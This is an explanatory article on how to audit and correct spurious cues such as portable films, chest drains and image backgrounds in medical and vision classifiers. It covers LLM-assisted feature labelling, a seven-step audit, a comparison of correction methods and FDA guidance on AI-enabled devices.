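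The other prompt did not mention drains. It defined a spurious cue as something that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung but tends to occur with the label. Its examples included medical devices, image borders, text, and signs of how staff took the X-ray. With this prompt, Claude flagged 38 features, including 18 of the 24. The other 20 included heart-monitor leads and a strip of black padding at the edge of the image.

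So Claude could recognise a drain or a border in highlighted X-rays and apply a standard that people had given it. This is useful because sorting 120 features by hand is tedious, and with the general prompt Claude found cues that the narrow prompt left out. But the verdict that drains are spurious came from the researchers, who knew what the classifier was for. A manager who wanted to count treated patients would need a prompt that lists drains as legitimate evidence.

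Portable films are harder to judge because they are good evidence of disease in hospital A but worthless in hospital B. Under both prompts, such cues count as spurious in every hospital. Claude saw five X-rays per feature and no information about the hospital, so it had no basis for making an exception for hospital A.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, give a language model a looser standard. They erase concepts from a classifier's activations to find the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep or change a prediction. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then sorts a list of words by whether they are relevant to a label. An explanation counts as fully plausible if every concept it lists as present is relevant and every concept it lists as absent is irrelevant.

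In their prompt, Canizales and colleagues define a concept as relevant if its presence provides useful information about the class, and they give "wet" as a relevant concept for "ship". But when they discuss the results, they name water in pictures of ships as a typical spurious feature, because it appears with ships but isn't part of what makes something a ship. Water is clearly relevant by the definition in the prompt. A chest drain is also relevant to a collapsed lung by that definition, but Fel prompted Claude to treat it as spurious.

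Gemini received only the words in each explanation, and those words may mislabel the classifier's activations. For example, the most common explanations for correctly classified ships included a combination of boat, sausage, wreck and sea. The classifier could be using sausages as a strange shortcut, or the activation pattern labelled "sausage" could stand for something else. The classifier in this example was CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and CLIP also supplied the concepts. For the other classifiers, the researchers had to translate between CLIP's activations and the classifier's own, which can introduce further errors. Canizales and colleagues suggest this may be why one type of network had the least plausible explanations.

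Canizales and colleagues also tried removing the concepts from the pictures themselves. An image editor erased the sea and the freight from photographs of ships, for example, and other concepts from pictures of deer, cars and frogs. The classifier still gave the correct answer for 96% of the edited pictures. The erased concepts were still present in the activations, which they attribute to the network inferring them from the rest of the picture. It is also possible that the concept they call "sea" partly measures how much the picture looks like a ship. In that case, Gemini would be judging the plausibility of a word that doesn't describe the cue.

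*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes another use for models that read images and text. It treats an explanation as a claim that can turn out to be false, and uses such a model to help measure how well the claim predicts a classifier's behaviour. If the explanation is that a classifier uses the sea, the classifier's answers should change when the sea is removed. An auditor can check the language model's output against the classifier without deciding which cues are proper, but she can't check a score of how spurious the sea is until she has decided what the classifier is for.

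## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

Once an auditor has decided what a model is for, she can judge each cue against that purpose. Five verdicts are possible:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Accept | The cue is good evidence everywhere the model will run, and using it serves the model's purpose |
| Accept within stated limits | This holds only for certain places, periods or tasks, and someone will check that the model stays within them |
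| Correct | The cue is unsuitable, but the model has enough other evidence to be worth repairing |
| Reject | The cue is unsuitable, and a repair is impossible or would leave too little |
| Unresolved | Evidence that could change the verdict is missing |

A cue is not accepted until the auditor has enough evidence to resolve it. While the auditor gathers that evidence, the hospital can run the model in the background without showing its output to anyone who treats patients.

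### Seven steps

The steps below are a synthesis of methods from the studies above, and nobody has tested them as a single procedure.

1. State the use. Write down who will see the output, what they will do with it and in which hospitals. A new use can change every later answer, so it needs a new audit.
2. Confirm reliance. Change only the cue and compare the effect with that of a similar edit elsewhere in the image. If a test that can detect reliance finds none, there is nothing to judge. If no clean edit is possible, the cue may stay unresolved.
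3. Trace the route from cue to label. Find out who took the images, who labelled them and who chose them. If the link exists only because someone joined two collections, the cue is unsuitable for new patients.
4. Test stability where the model will run. Count how often the cue appears in sick and healthy patients, for each hospital and period. If the likelihood ratio varies, the auditor can't accept the cue without limits.
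5. Check what the cue adds. List what the user knows before she sees the output. If she already knows the cue, the developer should either tell her that the score includes it or take it out. If the cue appears only after a diagnosis, it is unsuitable for a model meant to find unnoticed cases.
6. Check for harm. Compare missed cases and false alarms between patients with and without the cue, and between groups such as men and women. A cue that improves the average can still fail here if one group bears most of the errors.
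7. Obtain blinded expert judgement. Show experts the images with and without the cue, hide the model's output, and ask them what differs and which way it should affect the prediction. If they notice that the edit also changed a real sign of disease, return to step 2.

Experts judge a cue last because people can think of a medical reason for almost any cue, and by this point the records have ruled out some of those reasons. A cue whose likelihood ratio varies between hospitals still fails even if an expert approves of it, but an expert's objection can be grounds for revisiting any earlier step.

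### One model, two uses

Suppose a model estimates the probability of a lung disease from a chest X-ray, using a faint shadow in the lungs and whether the film is portable. The developer trained it on patients from hospital A in the earlier example, where 120 of the 200 sick patients and 120 of the 800 healthy ones have portable films. The shadow appears in 60% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, whichever type of film they have, and the model gives both cues the right weight for hospital A.

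Hospital A wants to use the model to set the order in which radiologists read the day's films. The radiologists will read every film and won't see the scores. The developer also wants to sell the model to many hospitals as a diagnostic tool that flags every patient with a probability above 50%. Step 1 therefore produces two audits.

Steps 2 and 3 give the same results in both audits. When the auditor edits a portable film with a shadow to look like an ordinary one, the score falls from 67% to 19%, while editing an empty patch barely changes it. The cue correlates with the disease because of how staff choose patients for portable films. If the portable films had come from a separate collection of sick patients, the model would have failed both audits at this point.

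The results differ at step 4. Suppose the likelihood ratio has stayed near 4 in hospital A for two years but ranges from 1 to 6 elsewhere. It is 1 in hospital B, where every film is portable. With the 50% threshold, the model flags 108 of 1,000 patients in hospital A, and 72 of those flagged are sick. In hospital B, it flags 360 of 1,000, and only 120 of those are sick.

The queue is less sensitive to this problem. If hospital A started taking only portable films, the cue would raise every patient's score, so the order would depend on the shadow alone. The cue would no longer help radiologists, but it wouldn't mislead them. A partial change could do more damage. If staff began taking portable films of everyone who had just had surgery, many recovering patients would move ahead of sicker ones.

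At step 5, the diagnostic tool has another problem, because a doctor who knows that her patient is bedridden may count that fact twice. The radiologists can't do this with a score they never see. But the hospital's records already show which films are portable, so a simple rule could put those first without any model. The auditor should check whether the model does better than that rule. The table gives the average number of films that radiologists would read before reaching a sick patient's film:

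| Order of reading | Sick, portable film | Sick, ordinary film | All sick patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Portable films first | 120 | 620 | 320 |
| Shadow only | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Shadow and type of film (the model) | 102 | 518 | 268 |

The model's order is the best on average, but step 6 shows that the 80 sick patients with ordinary films wait slightly longer than they would in a random order, and much longer than if the model used only the shadow. This hardly matters if radiologists finish the queue within an hour. If the last films wait until the next morning, the hospital should set a maximum wait for ordinary films. It should also ask whether bedridden patients need priority, since nurses are already watching them.

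The diagnostic tool does worse at this step. It gives a patient with an ordinary film a probability of only 19%, even when the film shows a shadow, so it would miss all 80 sick patients who were well enough to go to the X-ray room. That probability is correct for these patients in hospital A, but a tool that can never flag them is not much use for finding the disease.

For step 7, two radiologists and a technician compare original and edited films without seeing the scores. They find no change in the lungs and correctly predict that a portable film raises the score. The technician adds that the emergency department will get its own portable machine in the spring, which the auditor could not have learned from past records.

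The auditor accepts the cue for the queue, with limits. The hospital may use the model only to decide the order in which films are read, must keep the scores hidden and must cap the wait for ordinary films. It must also count portable films in sick and healthy patients every month, and repeat the audit when the new machine arrives. For diagnosis across many hospitals, she decides to correct the model rather than reject it, because the shadow it also uses is real evidence of disease. She would have rejected the model if it had used only the type of film. If the other hospitals had no record of which films were portable, she would have left the cue unresolved there.

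### The price of removing the cue

The obvious correction is to make the model ignore the type of film. In hospital A, its AUC would fall from 0.79 to 0.65, and radiologists would read an average of 380 films before reaching a sick patient's film, up from 268. In hospital B, the AUC would stay at 0.65 because the type of film never helped to rank patients there.

The corrected model would give a patient with a shadow a probability of 33% in both hospitals. That is right for hospital B and for an average patient in hospital A, but it is below the threshold, so the tool would flag nobody. A doctor could still use the probability as one piece of evidence alongside what she knows about the patient, but the tool could not make the diagnosis alone.

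Another option is to remove the cue from the image score and enter the type of film separately, with a weight that each hospital calculates from its own records. This keeps the information, but each hospital has to recalculate the weight when its routines change.

### Training a network to ignore a background

Removing a cue from an image model is harder than deleting a column from a table. Fel and colleagues, whose method also improved the collapsed-lung classifier, tested it on a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture of a water bird had a water background and every training picture of a land bird had a land background. Nothing in the 2,066 training pictures therefore favored learning to use the bird over the background.

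They supplied the reason separately. They took 64 birds, showed each one on both backgrounds, and averaged the difference between the network's activations for the two versions. This gave a direction $v$ along which the activations change when only the background changes. They then trained the network to minimise

$$L = R + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big]$$

where $R$ is the ordinary training loss, $z$ stands for the activations, and $\nu(z,v)$ measures how strongly the output responds to a change along $v$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network may still encode the background, but it pays a price if its answer depends on it. Because the direction can shift during training, they recalculated it every 100 steps.

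Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Applying the penalty to the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how the response was measured.

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of measure. In a test where the rest of the network stayed fixed, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the averaged difference and about 80% with a direction from a classifier trained to detect the background. A direction that detects a cue well may therefore work poorly for removing it.

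This is strong evidence that a developer can correct a model's reliance on a known cue even when the training labels never contradict it. But the correction required pairs of pictures that differed only in the background, which are easy to make by pasting birds onto photographs. The medical equivalent would be a portable and an ordinary film of the same patient taken at nearly the same time. Hospitals have some such pairs, but a patient who can stand for an ordinary film on Tuesday is probably healthier than she was when she had a portable one in bed on Monday, so the films would also differ because she had partly recovered.

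### Rules that depend on the situation

A penalty can also apply only in certain situations. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the rule "rely on the tongue when it is visible, otherwise on the ears". They used a sparse autoencoder to find features for the parts of the dog, then penalised reliance on an unwanted part only when a particular feature was active:

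$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \mathbf{1}(c_k>0)\,\nu(z,v_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $c_k$ is the activity of the feature that identifies situation $k$, and $v_k$ is the direction the classifier should ignore in that situation. The penalty applies only when the feature is active, because $\mathbf{1}(c_k>0)$ is 1 then and 0 otherwise.

The original classifier's heat maps covered much of the head. Training with the rule didn't require anyone to mark tongues or ears in the training pictures. Afterward, the heat maps concentrated on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it wasn't. Fel and colleagues report that masking parts of the pictures confirmed the change.

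A model doesn't need to identify spaniels by their tongues, but it could follow the same kind of rule to use portable films in hospital A and ignore them in hospital B. However, a hospital's policy, unlike a tongue, isn't visible in the picture. The model might recognise hospital A from the look of its films, but the rule would then be wrong as soon as the policy changed. It would be safer for the hospital to supply the policy as a separate input.

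### When only the explanation improves

Some developers try to correct a model by correcting its explanations. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the part of each training image that should matter, and training uses these marks to guide the model. One version penalises heat outside the marked area, which was the lungs in the work by Batchuluun and colleagues.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes what a network relies on. They pasted small pictures of clothes onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in up to 95% of the training images but was random in the main test.

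Two of the training methods acted on the heat map, either by penalising heat outside the clothes or by matching the map to the clothes' outline. On average, these raised the share of heat on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A third method instead added copies of the images that showed only the clothes to the training data, which raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

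Constraining the explanations changed behaviour, but much less than it changed the maps. Even the small gains in accuracy may be overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test with random shortcuts, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't build.

Training on the clothes alone worked best against the coloured square and the strongly matched backgrounds, which are easy to cut away. It helped less against the tint, which also covers the clothes. The subtle differences between two hospitals' X-rays are more like the tint, because they extend across the lungs.

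Dembinsky and colleagues also combined the methods and added one that discourages confident answers when the clothes are missing. When the square agreed with 95% of the labels, the combination made the network rely more on the clothes and shifted the heat towards them. However, the maps became less accurate at showing what still affected the output. The researchers suggest that training had changed the explanation more than the behaviour. After a correction like this, an auditor can't treat a heat map that looks right as evidence of success and should repeat the edits from step 2.

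### Five corrections compared

Delzer and Bender compared correction methods under conditions that a small hospital might face. In most tests, they had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. The rarest combinations of label and cue had only 8 training and 2 validation images.

Two of the tests used microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. In one, almost all the cancer came from one hospital and almost all the healthy tissue from the other. In the other, the cancer again came almost entirely from one hospital, but the healthy tissue came equally from both. A further test used 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, which the model had to classify as resting or growing, with size as the cue. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and cue:

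| Correction | Cancer, both labels tied to a hospital | Cancer, one label tied to a hospital | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Give more weight to groups with many errors | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Remove the cue's direction from the activations | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
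| Add counterfactual images with corrected labels | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

Adding counterfactual images did best in six of the study's nine tests. But Bender helped develop that method, and a model trained on balanced images supplied the labels in place of a human expert. In the second cancer test, the method left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. No method is reliable enough to use without testing the result.

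The other four methods require knowing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images automatically by grouping similar heat maps, but this failed completely on some datasets. On another, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there. Choosing the settings was also unreliable because, with two validation images in a rare group, one changed answer moves the average accuracy by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences between methods in the table.

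Removing a cue's direction from the activations can also remove valid information. Delzer and Bender explain that the removal leaves the genuine signs intact only if their directions are at right angles to the cue's. On chest X-rays, the directions for the view and the apparent size of the heart almost certainly overlap, so a model that can no longer use the view may also get worse at detecting enlarged hearts. A feature may also be a shortcut for one label and good evidence for another, and removing it affects both.

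In the follicle test, Delzer and Bender treat size as a confounder because the number of cell layers determines a follicle's stage. But 459 of the 576 growing follicles are large, compared with 155 of the 931 resting ones, so large size has a likelihood ratio of about 4.8 for growth. A laboratory that receives follicles in these proportions could reasonably use size when the cell layers are blurred. The average in the table gives small growing follicles as much weight as the far more common large ones, so a correction can improve the average while making the model less accurate on the follicles the laboratory usually receives.

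### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because the FDA found them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), makes non-binding recommendations about what developers should submit. In October 2026, the agency made finalising the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

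The draft warns about confounders that the training and test data share, such as a single machine used for all the diseased patients. Test data should therefore generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

Testing at three sites could still miss the problem with portable films if all three had similar policies. The subgroup results that the FDA requests are more likely to expose it. The draft asks developers to report performance by patient characteristics such as age, sex and race, and by how and where staff acquired the images, including whether the patient was standing or resting and whether the image came from intensive care. For the hypothetical diagnostic tool, a separate result for standing patients in hospital A would show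 that the tool missed all 80 who were sick.
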